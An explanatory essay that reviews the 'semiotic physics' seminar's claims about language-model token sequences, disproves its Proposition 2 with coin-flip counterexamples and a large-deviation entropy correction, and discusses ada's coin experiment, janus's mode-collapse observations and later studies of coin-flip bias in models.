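Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24 and it immediately outputs "408". All the multiplication happened inside the network, and the text shows only the question and the result. Running the model a thousand times would show how often it gets the answer right, and perhaps what kinds of mistakes it makes, but probably not how it multiplies.

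Still, completely understanding a single step would leave many questions open. The toy model's rule is completely known, yet one sees its tendency to get stuck on one word only by working out what happens over many steps. Erik thought that Lyapunov exponents could become nice tools for studying trajectories but probably wouldn't give deep insight into how an AI thinks. That seems right for the multiplication, but to learn whether a model will get caught in a loop, one needs to study the trajectory.

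Erik said the objection depends on where most of the cognitive work happens. At the time, most of it happened inside the network, between one token and the next. He thought this might change if people came to rely more on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, or on hierarchies of many interacting models.

The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so much of their method is now in the text, where researchers can experiment on it. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. If a researcher changes 68 to 78 and the model goes on to answer 418 instead of 408, the written step affected the answer. *Forking Fast* also studies trajectories, and it found sudden shifts in the mix of final answers that no single prediction would reveal.

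The objection is still partly right, because a model can do computations that don't appear in its written reasoning. janus pointed out that training encourages a transformer to do internal computations at one token that help it predict later ones, since later steps can look up the results. A model might also settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. If the altered calculation still ends in 408, with no sign that the model noticed the error, the written step probably didn't produce the answer, and finding out what did requires looking inside the network. Even when the written steps do matter, the model still uses the same enormous rule to get from "17 × 20" to "340".

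The new models also fit the seminar's theory poorly because they owe much of their long reasoning to reinforcement learning, a kind of training whose effects Kirchner thought were hard to describe using the simulator view. Trajectories are now more worth studying, but mostly in models unlike the base models that the seminar's theory was meant to describe.

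## Whether the two propositions hold

The seminar hoped its definitions would lead to theorems, and Jan K stated two propositions about token bridges. A token bridge is a sequence of tokens that starts at one chosen token and ends at another, such as "cat and a dog". Jan K gave this bridge a length of 3, the number of steps, but his formulas use the number of tokens, which is 4. Here the length $B$ is the number of tokens, including both ends.

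According to Proposition 1, any given sequence of tokens becomes vanishingly unlikely as it grows. This holds for ordinary language models once the proposition is repaired. According to Proposition 2, the chance of getting from one token to another by any route depends on the single most likely bridge between them. This is false, even in the revised version that came with a proof.

### Counting to ten

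According to the January version of Proposition 1, the probability of a bridge between two fixed end tokens always falls as the bridge gets longer, and tends to zero.

Erik refuted the first half with a counting example. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 is shorter than the full count from 1 to 10, but most models would give it a much lower probability. Suppose that after "7" a model gives "10" a probability of 0.001 and "8" a probability of 0.95, and that it also gives 0.95 to "9" after "8" and to "10" after "9". From "7" onward, the short sequence has a probability of 0.001 and the long one $0.95^3$, or about 0.86. The bridge with two more tokens is therefore more than 800 times as likely.

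The proof sketch treated the probability of a longer bridge as that of a shorter one multiplied by extra factors below 1. But inserting tokens in the middle also changes the probability of the last token, and Erik thought the sketch left out this change. Kirchner accepted the counterexample. He explained that the group had meant to leave the end open, so that a sequence grows only by adding tokens after the last one. Its probability then can't rise, because each new token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1.

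### Loops that may never end

The second half of the claim, that the probability tends to zero, needs more than this, because a quantity can fall forever and still stay above some positive number. One commenter gave the extreme case of a model that writes another 0 with probability 1 at every step, so the endless run of zeros also has probability 1. A real model's formula for probabilities never gives exactly 1, but another commenter pointed out that the proposition can still fail, because the probability of continuing a loop can approach 1 too quickly for the probability of the whole sequence to tend to zero.

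Suppose a model has written $n$ zeros in a row, and the chance that it now writes something else is $1/n$. If the run starts with two zeros, the chance that it gets past $N$ zeros is

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4} \cdots \frac{N-1}{N} = \frac{1}{N}$$

which tends to zero. If the chance of escape is $1/n^2$ instead, the product is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^2}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{3^2}\right) \cdots \left(1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\right) = \frac{N+1}{2N}$$

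which tends to one half. The model can leave the loop at every step, yet half the time it never does. The commenter's own example had an escape probability of $1/n^{1.001}$. This also leaves a positive limit, though for a run that starts with two zeros it comes to only about $10^{-434}$.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give the exact test. If $p_n$ is the chance of escape at step $n$, and is always below 1, then

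$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty} (1 - p_n) = 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p_n = \infty$$

If the chances of leaving the loop at successive steps are $1/2, 1/3, 1/4, \dots$, they add up to infinity, so the loop ends. If the chances shrink faster, as in $1/4, 1/9, 1/16, \dots$, they add up to only about 0.64, so the loop may never end.

They were studying whether a model's text is certain to end, and one of their examples, a tiny neural network, contradicts the January version. The network can write only the letter "a" or a marker that ends the text. The chance of the end marker is $1/(e^t + 1)$, where $t$ counts the letters so far, so it is 50% at the start, 27% after one letter and 12% after two. The chance never reaches zero, but it shrinks so fast that the network writes "a" forever about 30% of the time.

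### The February repair

The January text that Erik quoted used the word "non-degenerate" without defining it, and he took it to mean that no probability is exactly 1. The February version defines a model as non-degenerate if there is some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, after almost any text, no next token has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$.

The proof is then short. Each added token multiplies the probability of the sequence by at most $1 - \varepsilon$, so

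$$P(s_1, \dots, s_B) = \prod_{i=1}^{B} P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}) \le (1 - \varepsilon)^B$$

and the right-hand side tends to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, for instance, no sequence of 100 tokens can have a probability above 0.00003. If $k$ steps are exceptions to the rule, the bound becomes $(1 - \varepsilon)^{B-k}$, which still tends to zero.

One commenter saw a problem with the words "almost any". If texts must fit in a context window, there are only finitely many, so a condition that allows finitely many exceptions excludes nothing. If texts can have any length, the condition does exclude something, but perhaps too much. The commenter suspected that the more often a model has repeated a string, the more likely it is to repeat it again. If that probability climbs to 1, the condition fails for infinitely many texts (with one extra zero, two extra zeros, and so on), however small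 $\varepsilon$ is.

In his notes on the proposition, Jan K conceded that real models may be degenerate when they fall into a very strong loop, and that the sequence's probability can then stay above zero. He also wrote that it would be nice to understand better when the condition holds.

For transformers, the work of Du and colleagues nearly settles this. They proved that when a transformer has a fixed number of layers, its outputs stay within a fixed range however long the text is. The token scores are therefore bounded too, so every token keeps at least some minimum probability $\delta$. With $N$ tokens in the vocabulary, no token's probability can exceed $1 - (N-1)\delta$. Du and colleagues needed this minimum only for the end marker, to show that a transformer's text always ends eventually, but the same reasoning shows that a transformer is non-degenerate without exception. One commenter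 had argued for the same conclusion from the limited context window, but the theorem doesn't require that limit.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and ordinary sampling. Kirchner thought the finite precision of computers made a fixed $\varepsilon$ reasonable, as long as probabilities round to something below 1, but standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number up to 1 if it is within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1. Sampling at temperature zero gives the top token a probability of 1 at every step. Nucleus sampling, a common method that discards unlikely tokens before the draw, can do the same inside a strong loop. In all these cases the repeating text can keep its probability forever, as in the commenter's first example.

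Even where Proposition 1 holds, it may have little relevance to texts of realistic length, because it doesn't fix the size of $\delta$. If the chance of leaving a loop at each token never falls below one in a million, the loop is certain to end, but it could have an even chance of lasting at least about 693,000 tokens.

The proposition also doesn't mean that anything unusual has happened when a model writes a long text. Every sequence of 100 fair coin flips has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and one of them is certain to occur. Jan K moved from Proposition 1 to Proposition 2 by remarking that "we will typically be dealing with small probabilities", so a technique for unlikely events should apply. But the small probabilities are those of individual texts. The event he wanted to study, that a text ends in a particular token, includes an enormous number of texts, so it need not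 be unlikely.

### One bridge in place of all of them

Two tokens usually have many bridges between them. For example, "cat and a dog", "cat with a dog" and "cat versus a dog" all connect "cat" to "dog". The probability of getting from "cat" to "dog" is the sum of the probabilities of all these bridges. Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because the number of bridges grows exponentially with their length. With GPT-2's vocabulary, any two tokens have over 2.5 billion four-token bridges between them, counting the two end tokens.

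Proposition 2 was supposed to make the sum unnecessary. Its first version, given without a proof, related the chance of reaching the end token to the probability of the most likely bridge. One reader couldn't tell what it meant, because the length $B$ went to infinity on one side of the formula and stayed finite on the other. The reader guessed it meant that the total is not much higher than the largest term, and thought this was false for language models. The counterexample was a bridge of 1,000 tokens from "the" to "the". "The" is one of the most common words in English, so the chance of finding it at position 1,000 is perhaps one in twenty. Any particular 1,000-token text ending in "the" is normally far less likely than that.

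Erik similarly argued that knowing a text begins with "This" reveals almost nothing about the thousandth token, whose probability should be close to its ordinary frequency. If a single sequence did have a comparable probability, he thought it would have to be something silly like "this this this", in which case the proposition might address the wrong question. A linguist in the comments also found the proposition "sketchy".

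Kirchner replied that over a long enough distance, all bridges from the first token to any other are about equally difficult, so only the general frequency of the end token matters. He began to suspect his formula was missing a minus sign or a logarithm. Erik still had doubts about dividing by the length, which he thought would suit some systems but not others. Kirchner also conceded that talking about bridges may have been confusing.

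The February version starts with what Jan K called the average action of a bridge, which is its negative log-probability per token:

$$J(\bar{s}) = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \ln P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

A bridge with average action $J$ has probability $e^{-BJ}$, so the likeliest bridge is the one with the lowest average action. The name comes from mechanics, where the action is a number for each path an object might take, and the path it really takes is often the one with the smallest action. Writing $P_B$ for the total probability of all bridges of length $B$ between the two tokens, the proposition is

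$$\lim_{B \to \infty} \frac{1}{B} \ln P_B = -\lim_{B \to \infty} \min_{\bar{s}} J(\bar{s})$$

For long bridges, Jan K read this as $P_B \approx e^{-B \min J}$. This approximation would replace a sum over all bridges with a search for the one that minimizes $J$.

To prove it, he took the likeliest bridge, with average action $J^*$, out of the sum:

$$P_B = e^{-BJ^*}\left(1 + \sum_{\text{other bridges}} e^{-B(J(\bar{s}) - J^*)}\right)$$

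Taking logarithms and dividing by $B$ gives $-J^*$ plus a correction equal to $1/B$ times the logarithm of the bracket. Every other bridge has a higher average action than the best one, so each term inside the bracket shrinks rapidly to zero. Jan K concluded that the correction vanishes.

### The fair coin

Neither Jan K nor the commenters tried the revised proposition on a fair coin, so this calculation and the ones that follow from it are new. Let the tokens be 0 and 1, each with probability one half at every step, and take bridges that start and end with 0. Each bridge of $B$ flips has probability $2^{-B}$. The two ends are fixed and the other $B - 2$ flips are free, so there are $2^{B-2}$ bridges. The total is

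$$P_B = 2^{B-2} \cdot 2^{-B} = \frac{1}{4}$$

at every length, which is just the chance that two particular flips both come up 0. The left side of Proposition 2 is therefore $\frac{1}{B} \ln \frac{1}{4}$, which tends to 0. But every bridge has an average action of $\ln 2$, so the right side is $-\ln 2$, or about −0.69. For 20 flips, Jan K's approximation gives about one in a million, while the correct answer is one in four.

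The mistake in the proof is in the bracket. Each term may shrink, but the number of terms grows exponentially, as Jan K observed when he introduced the sum. For the fair coin the terms don't shrink, because all the bridges are equally likely and every term equals 1. The bracket then equals $2^{B-2}$, and its logarithm divided by $B$ tends to $\ln 2$, so the correction that was supposed to vanish cancels the main term completely.

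Jan K suggested that the principle would also work for other events, such as "tails in the third position" or "at least two times heads". With a fair coin, the chance of tails on the third flip is one half however many flips follow, and the chance of at least two heads approaches 1 as the number of flips grows. The most likely single sequence again has probability $2^{-B}$, so the approximation fails for these events as well.

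### Why the two propositions conflict

Proposition 2 fails for every model that satisfies the assumption of Proposition 1, not only for one as simple as a fair coin.

If no token ever has a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, every bridge has an average action of at least $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. This is a positive number, so Proposition 2 would make the chance of reaching any given end token shrink exponentially with the length. But a text has to have some token at position $B$. Added up over all possible end tokens, the totals must equal the probability of the starting token, which doesn't depend on $B$:

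$$\sum_{s_b} P_B(s_a \to s_b) = P(s_a)$$

At every length, the totals for the $N$ end tokens sum to $P(s_a)$, so at least one token has a total of $P(s_a)/N$ or more. Since there are finitely many tokens, some token must have a total that large at infinitely many lengths. Proposition 2 is false for that token, because the left side can't have a negative limit.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the text is 5,000 tokens long. By Jan K's approximation, no end token could have a probability above $0.99^{5000}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-22}$. Even with GPT-2's large vocabulary, the probabilities of all possible end tokens would sum to less than $10^{-17}$, but they should sum to 1 given the starting token.

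Allowing finitely many exceptions to the bound makes no difference, because their effect on the average disappears as the text gets longer. The propositions can agree in a degenerate model. If the chance of leaving a run of $n$ zeros is $1/n^2$, the run has a one-half chance of never ending. This is the kind of loop that makes Proposition 1 fail, and it also makes both sides of Proposition 2 tend to zero when the end token is 0.

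### A coin that tends to repeat itself

Jan K thought that a plot of the imitation coin flips from ada supported Proposition 2. A coin with a habit of repeating itself does look more promising than a fair one, because one sequence is far likelier than the rest. Suppose the first flip is fair and every later flip repeats the last face with probability 0.9. Over 20 flips, the likeliest sequence that ends in 0 is all zeros, with probability

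$$0.5 \times 0.9^{19} \approx 0.068$$

By symmetry, the chance that the last flip is 0 is exactly 0.5, more than seven times as high. The difference comes from sequences that switch faces at least once.

| Switches between faces | Number of sequences ending in 0 | Probability of each | Probability together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.0075 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 171 | 0.00083 | 0.143 |
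| 3 | 969 | 0.000093 | 0.090 |
| 4 or more | 523,128 | 0.00001 or less | 0.057 |

A sequence with one switch is a ninth as likely as all zeros, but there are 19 places to put the switch, so together these sequences are about twice as likely as all zeros. The gap widens with length. At 100 flips, all zeros has a probability of about 0.000015, while the chance of ending in 0 is still 0.5. In the limit, the left side of Proposition 2 is 0 and the right side is $\ln 0.9$, or about −0.105.

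For a simple coin like this, searching for the most likely path doesn't save any work either. One can find it by working forward one flip at a time and remembering the most likely path to each face. Adding the paths' probabilities at each step, instead of keeping only the highest, gives the total probability with the same effort. Neither shortcut works for a real language model, because the next token depends on the whole window. Jan K admitted that finding the best bridge may mean listing all of them.

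### The missing entropy term

Large deviation theory, the branch of mathematics from which Jan K borrowed the principle, handles this by counting. Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, starts with $n$ fair random bits and asks for the probability that a fraction $r$ of them are ones. Every sequence has probability $2^{-n}$, and for large $n$ the answer is approximately

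$$P(r) \approx e^{-n[\ln 2 - H(r)]}, \qquad H(r) = r \ln\frac{1}{r} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

The expression in square brackets is called the rate function. Its first term, $\ln 2$, is the negative log-probability per bit of any single sequence, which Jan K would call the average action. The second term, $H(r)$, is the entropy, which is the exponential growth rate of the number of sequences with a fraction $r$ of ones. The rate is therefore the average action minus the entropy.

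At $r = 1/2$ the entropy is also $\ln 2$, so the rate is zero, and balanced sequences aren't rare. At $r = 1$ only one sequence qualifies, so the entropy is zero and the probability of that single path is exactly right. For $r$ between these values, the probability of a single path is a poor estimate even when the event is rare. For example, the chance of exactly 75 ones in 100 bits is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. The rate function gives about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is too high by a factor of about ten because the formula keeps only the exponential factor. The probability of the best single sequence is $8 \times 10^{-31}$, which is too low by a factor of more than $10^{23}$.

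Proposition 2 can be corrected in the same way. Group the bridges by their average action $j$, and suppose that about $e^{Bs(j)}$ of them have each value. Each bridge in a group has probability $e^{-Bj}$, so the whole group has about $e^{-B(j - s(j))}$, and

$$\lim_{B \to \infty} \frac{1}{B} \ln P_B = -\min_j \,[\,j - s(j)\,]$$

Jan K's formula includes $j$ but omits $s(j)$. In physics, this is the difference between energy and free energy, which also accounts for how many arrangements have a given energy. For the coin that repeats itself, the dominant group consists of sequences that switch at about 10% of the steps. Their negative log-probability is 0.325 per flip, three times that of all zeros, but their entropy per flip is also 0.325. The two cancel, so the rate is zero, as it should be for an event with a constant probability of one half.

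Keeping only the largest term is a standard step in this theory, called Laplace's approximation. It works when the terms are groups and there aren't too many of them. Twenty flips have only 20 possible numbers of switches, and $B$ flips have $B$, so the total is at most $B$ times the largest group. After taking the logarithm and dividing by $B$, a factor of $B$ becomes negligible as $B$ grows, but a factor of $2^B$, the number of individual sequences, does not. *A basic introduction to large deviations* (2011) uses the approximation this way to get the rate function of one quantity from that of another. The first quantity's rate function already includes the count of sequences, so keeping only the largest term doesn't leave that count out. Jan K applied the approximation to individual sequences without first counting them.

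The result also may not be useful for the event he chose. Touchette defines a large deviation principle by the existence of the limit, and notes that the limit is zero whenever a probability shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The interesting cases are those where it is neither zero nor infinite. If "the" turns up at position 1,000 or 10,000 about as often as anywhere else, its rate is zero whether its frequency is 5% or 0.05%. A better event would be "the" making up a fifth of all the words in a text, which probably does become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer.

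### When one path does dominate

Part of Proposition 2 holds. The total can't be smaller than its largest term, so the most likely bridge always gives a lower bound, as one of the first readers pointed out. It gives a good estimate when the other bridges are few or extremely unlikely. That can happen over a moderate length if the model is in a strong loop or reproducing memorized text.

It also happens at low temperatures. At a fixed length, lowering the temperature $T$ leaves the number of bridges the same but increases the differences between them. For the coin that repeats itself, the odds in favor of repeating are nine to one at $T = 1$, 81 to one at $T = 0.5$ and 6,561 to one at $T = 0.25$. Among sequences of 20 flips that end in 0, the all-zero sequence has 13.5% of the probability at $T = 1$, 79% at $T = 0.5$ and 99.7% at $T = 0.25$.

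The general version is easy to prove. Let the cost of a token be the gap between its score and the highest score at that step, and let $G(\bar{s})$ be the sum of these costs along a bridge, leaving out the first token, which is given. As $T$ approaches zero, $T$ times the log-probability of a bridge approaches $-G(\bar{s})$. Adding up $M$ bridges can raise this by at most $T \ln M$, which vanishes because $M$ is fixed. So

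$$\lim_{T \to 0} T \ln P_B = -\min_{\bar{s}} G(\bar{s})$$

This is close to what Jan K wanted, and it resembles Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell's well-known work in large deviation theory on systems with very weak random noise. But it holds only when the length is fixed and the temperature falls. If the temperature is instead fixed at 0.25 and the number of flips grows to a million, the coin will almost certainly have switched many times, and the single path fails again.

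A footnote in the revised post still includes a request for the exact conditions that make the result true, with the comment that "the proof eludes us at this time". The footnote seems to be left over from January, but the request was reasonable. At a fixed temperature, the most likely bridge gives the correct rate exactly when the bracket in Jan K's proof grows more slowly than exponentially.

### Estimating how likely a rare text is

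To find the probability of a rare kind of output, researchers have to add up the probabilities of many texts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) does this for TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. Dorman and colleagues studied how often the model writes text that is very hard to read, and how often it writes completions with unusually high or low probability. The logarithm of a completion's probability is its average action times its length, with the sign reversed. Jan K looked for the lowest average action, whereas Dorman and colleagues studied how a closely related quantity varies across everything the model might write.

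Ordinary sampling would almost never produce the extreme cases, so the researchers used transition path sampling, a method from physics and chemistry. A program cuts a finished story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors, say, stories that are harder to read. Repeating this many times gives a collection with far too many unreadable stories. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each story, so that one the procedure makes 1,000 times as common as it should be counts as a thousandth of a story in the final estimate. They also combined collections with different amounts of bias so that both ordinary and extreme stories were well represented.

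*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare outputs without sampling from a biased distribution. The model writes many responses in parallel, and at intervals the program groups the unfinished ones and shifts sampling toward the most informative of them. Other researchers had already used transition path sampling to steer what a model writes, but the paper describes rare-event analysis of language models as at an early stage.

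## What was measured: coin flips and collapsed answers

The seminar ran one quantitative experiment. Jan K described it at the start of the semiotic physics post, before the definitions, and returned to it after Proposition 2 to check the formula.

### The ada coin

The model was ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. Jan K had it write coin flips, with " 1" for heads and " 0" for tails, because each of these strings, including the space, is a single token. Before every flip, Jan K set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero. The remaining two then have to be rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if ada gives " 0" a probability of 0.30 and " 1" a probability of 0.10, the coin lands on tails with probability 0.75.

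His first graph showed how likely sequences of each length were to end in heads or tails. For a fair coin, both chances are one half at every length. Sequences from ada ended in tails much more often than in heads. The flips also weren't independent, since the chance of heads changed with the earlier flips.

The second graph showed the probability of the most likely sequence with each ending. Each added flip halves the probability of any particular sequence of fair flips, but the probability of ada's most likely sequence fell much more slowly. The most likely sequence ending in tails was all tails. Jan K explained that once ada had written the same face four or five times in a row, it would "latch onto the pattern" and give that face a probability of almost 1 from then on.

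Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the first five tails have probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and every later one has 0.98. Then a run of 20 tails has a probability of about 21%, compared with about one in a million for a fair coin.

A third graph applied Proposition 2 to the same data. Jan K wrote that the most likely sequence scaled as the proposition requires.

### Why the match proves little

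ada's coin was stuck in a strong loop, where the most likely sequence alone can give a good estimate over a moderate length. Jan K had therefore checked Proposition 2 on a favorable case.

The formula also makes large errors look small, because it compares logarithms divided by the length. Suppose that at 20 flips the chance of ending in tails is 0.9 and the all-tails sequence has a probability of 0.3. The estimate is too low by a factor of three. After taking logarithms and dividing by 20, the two numbers become −0.005 and −0.060. These are close together on a scale that runs down to −0.69, the value for a fair coin.

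A stricter test would divide the probability of the most likely sequence ending in tails by the total probability of ending in tails, at each sequence length. If this ratio falls by a constant factor with every added flip, the proposition fails for ada too. Jan K didn't report the ratio, but the first two graphs contain the data needed to calculate it.

### What the post leaves out

The post doesn't include the prompt or the code, and its text doesn't state any probabilities or the range of lengths. A footnote says the same principle applies to other models, but the post gives no results for them.

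The prompt matters most because it uses " 0" to mean tails. Zeros are common in text for reasons unrelated to coins, so the preference for tails could be a preference for the digit. Jan K could have checked this by swapping the labels.

The prompt also affects how to interpret the lock-in. Suppose a predictor assigns a 95% probability to a list being a record of fair coin flips and 5% to it being a column of only zeros. Each zero doubles the odds that the list is such a column. After five zeros, the predictor should give another zero a probability of 81%, and after eight, 97%. A model that predicts documents well could therefore lock in about as quickly as ada did. This would be correct, because eight zeros in a row are good evidence that the list doesn't record fair coin flips.

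Removing the other tokens may also have made the loop look stronger than it was. Suppose after several zeros ada gave " 0" a probability of 0.45, " 1" a probability of 0.05, and everything else, such as a new line, 0.50. The unrestricted model would end the run 55% of the time, but with the other tokens removed, it would end the run only 10% of the time. Jan K also used this coin as an example of an absorbing sequence, but his method had removed most of the tokens that could have ended the run.

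### How to repeat the test

OpenAI withdrew ada in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun the original experiment. It is easy to repeat on a downloadable base model, because with only two possible tokens one can list every sequence instead of sampling.

1. Choose a prompt and two strings that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Some newer vocabularies separate the space from the digit, so " 0" may not work.
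2. Record the model's probabilities for the two strings after the prompt, then after the prompt plus each possible first flip, each possible pair of flips, and so on. For sequences of 15 flips this takes 32,767 lists of probabilities, which is a small job for a small model.
3. Save the probability that went to all other tokens, so that readers can see how much the restriction changed.
4. Rescale each pair, multiply along each sequence, and check that the probabilities of all 32,768 sequences add up to 1.
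5. Add up the sequences that end in each face, find the most likely one, and calculate the ratio described above.

This example calculates the probability that the third flip of an invented coin is tails. The first flip is tails with probability 0.6. The coin repeats a face with probability 0.7 after a single occurrence and 0.9 after two in a row. With 0 for tails and 1 for heads, the four sequences that end in tails are 000, 100, 010 and 110, with probabilities 0.378, 0.084, 0.054 and 0.028. They add up to 0.544, and 000 makes up 69% of that.

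Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues calculated trees like this from OpenAI's models in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023). For a pattern that repeats every three flips, they went six flips deep and added up the probabilities of the 3 sequences, out of 64, that continued the pattern. As controls, *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models revise their beliefs, uses prompts that describe the coin as fair, as having an unknown bias, or not at all, and swaps which letter stands for heads.

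A single reading of 1,000 zeros is enough to study the lock-in over longer runs, without computing the whole tree. A transformer makes a prediction at every position of a text it reads, so this reading gives the chance of leaving the run after each zero. The results would show how quickly that chance shrinks, which people debating Proposition 1 had only guessed at.

### "Mysteries of mode collapse"

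janus published a larger set of observations in November 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. "Mode collapse" is a term from research on image generators, some of which end up producing only a few kinds of picture. janus used it for a language model's drastic bias toward particular completions.

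One prompt was the question "Are bugs real?" At temperature 1, davinci's answers varied widely. text-davinci-002 kept answering that there is no one answer to this question, in nearly the same words, and often gave the next token a probability above 99%.

janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. With other prompts its favorite was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. An earlier account of janus's experiments, Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, reports a prompt for which the favorite was 63, at 36%.

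People also have favorite numbers, so a model that imitates a person shouldn't be perfectly random. To deal with this, janus wrote prompts in which someone only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still had a strong favorite, usually the highest number. It chose much more evenly when the prompt looked like a Python session, but this mostly stopped working when janus put the same code into a chat.

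The most relevant case for semiotic physics was the story about a Google employee and a chatbot that wants a lawyer, because Jan K later used this premise to introduce his three questions. When janus tried to generate such stories with text-davinci-002, the narrator kept walking out just as the plot was getting started. Restarting from a later point led to almost the same ending.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

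Raising the temperature did not restore variety to text-davinci-002's answers about bugs. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they quickly became incoherent. This is evidence against the suggestion, made by some people, that the model simply behaved like davinci at a lower temperature.

The temperature formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99. Ten sensible alternatives share 0.0099, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.0001. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token still gets 91%. At 2.0, it gets only 28%, and the sensible alternatives get 9%. The nonsensical tokens get the other 63% because there are so many of them, even though each one remains very unlikely.

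### An attractor, by example

janus then tested whether the answer about bugs was an attractor. At temperature zero, janus changed a few words partway through the answer and had the model continue. In one version, the text now said that some people naively "believe mere shadows to be substance". The model carried on from this sensibly for a while, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide whether or not to believe bugs are real. Only one of the changes that janus showed led to a different conclusion, that bugs are probably real.

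This is close to the procedure that Jan K's definition requires, because it removes the random draws and makes a small change. But janus didn't measure the distances between the texts and showed only a handful of changes to one answer, so this only illustrates an attractor. janus also reported finding no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. The best early example of an attractor therefore came from a kind of model that wasn't the main subject of semiotic physics.

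### The wrong cause

The original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second model scores highly. After publication, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. janus shortened the title, apologized for spreading the error, and left the observations unchanged.

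*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from March 2023, explains that OpenAI had instead trained the model on samples that people had rated highly. It also reports that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, didn't show the preference for 97 when tested. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model's probabilities weren't consistently more spread out than those of the two trained models.

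The follow-up also tried the lawyer story on davinci. Someone left in six of ten continuations, three got stuck in repetition, and one did neither. The extra training may therefore explain less about the unexpected departures than janus thought. But the temperature was 0.3, which makes any model's stories more alike, so this is weak evidence about how davinci behaves at temperature 1.

One commenter objected that the follow-up measured variety only in a single next token. A model could vary its wording in every sentence and still end every story the same way. The commenter suggested comparing whole texts with embeddings. The follow-up's author had tried that, but the software gave large distances between completions that were clearly similar. Jan K's proposed Lyapunov exponents depend on the same kind of software, so they may be unreliable too.

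janus's observation that text-davinci-002 was narrower than davinci holds up for the random number prompts. The explanation doesn't, since the narrowing appeared without RLHF and, on those prompts, was absent from a model that had it.

### The wedding parties

Jan K's example of stories that keep returning to a wedding party also comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*. janus heard it from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Researchers there had rewarded a GPT model for text that another program rated as positive in sentiment, and accidentally took the training too far. Whatever the prompt, the story ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there plausibly, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started a new one about a wedding.

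janus pointed out that this attractor seemed to be global, while text-davinci-002 had different ones for different kinds of prompt. The example is memorable, but it is a secondhand account with no published texts or counts, and according to Christiano the team tested only prompts from a collection of fiction. janus also described a case that OpenAI did publish, in which a model that the company had trained too hard to write summaries put every post into the same odd template, complete with "pls halp".

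### Was this semiotic physics?

*Mysteries of mode collapse* belongs only partly to semiotic physics. janus had supplied the seminar's theory, the seminar's first post links to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, and Jan K took examples from it. It also follows metasemi's method of observation. But it came out two months before the semiotic physics post and uses none of that post's definitions or formulas. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought the main contribution of *Mysteries of mode collapse* was to popularize the term "mode collapse" and a style of research in which the questions come from watching models instead of being fixed in advance.

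### Coins in newer models

Later researchers, who were not testing semiotic physics, repeated parts of both experiments with better controls. Their results support the general finding that models are biased when they simulate coin flips, but not ada's bias toward tails.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven assistants to toss a fair coin. Each assistant got the request 50 times in each of four languages, at temperature 1, and could not reason first. In English, GPT 5.1 chose heads 84% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose tails. Some of the smaller biases could be luck. The share of heads in 50 fair tosses has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so Kimi K2.5's 36% heads is only about two standard deviations below 50%.

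The language of the request could reverse the bias. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. GPT 5.1 was close to fair in Chinese, at 54 to 46. Jan K's missing prompt is a serious gap because different wording might have changed ada's most likely answer.

These were single tosses in separate conversations, whereas ada wrote whole sequences. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compares the two methods by asking 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, including a coin that should land on one side 70% of the time. When asked for one number in each of 1,000 separate requests, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When asked for all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best passed on 40%.

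The test is strict enough that a failure may be too small to matter in practice. With 1,000 flips, a coin that should come up heads 70% of the time fails if it is off by about 4 percentage points. The difference between the two situations is still informative, because a model can use its earlier numbers to correct an imbalance within a single long reply but not across separate requests.

### Avoiding runs and falling into them

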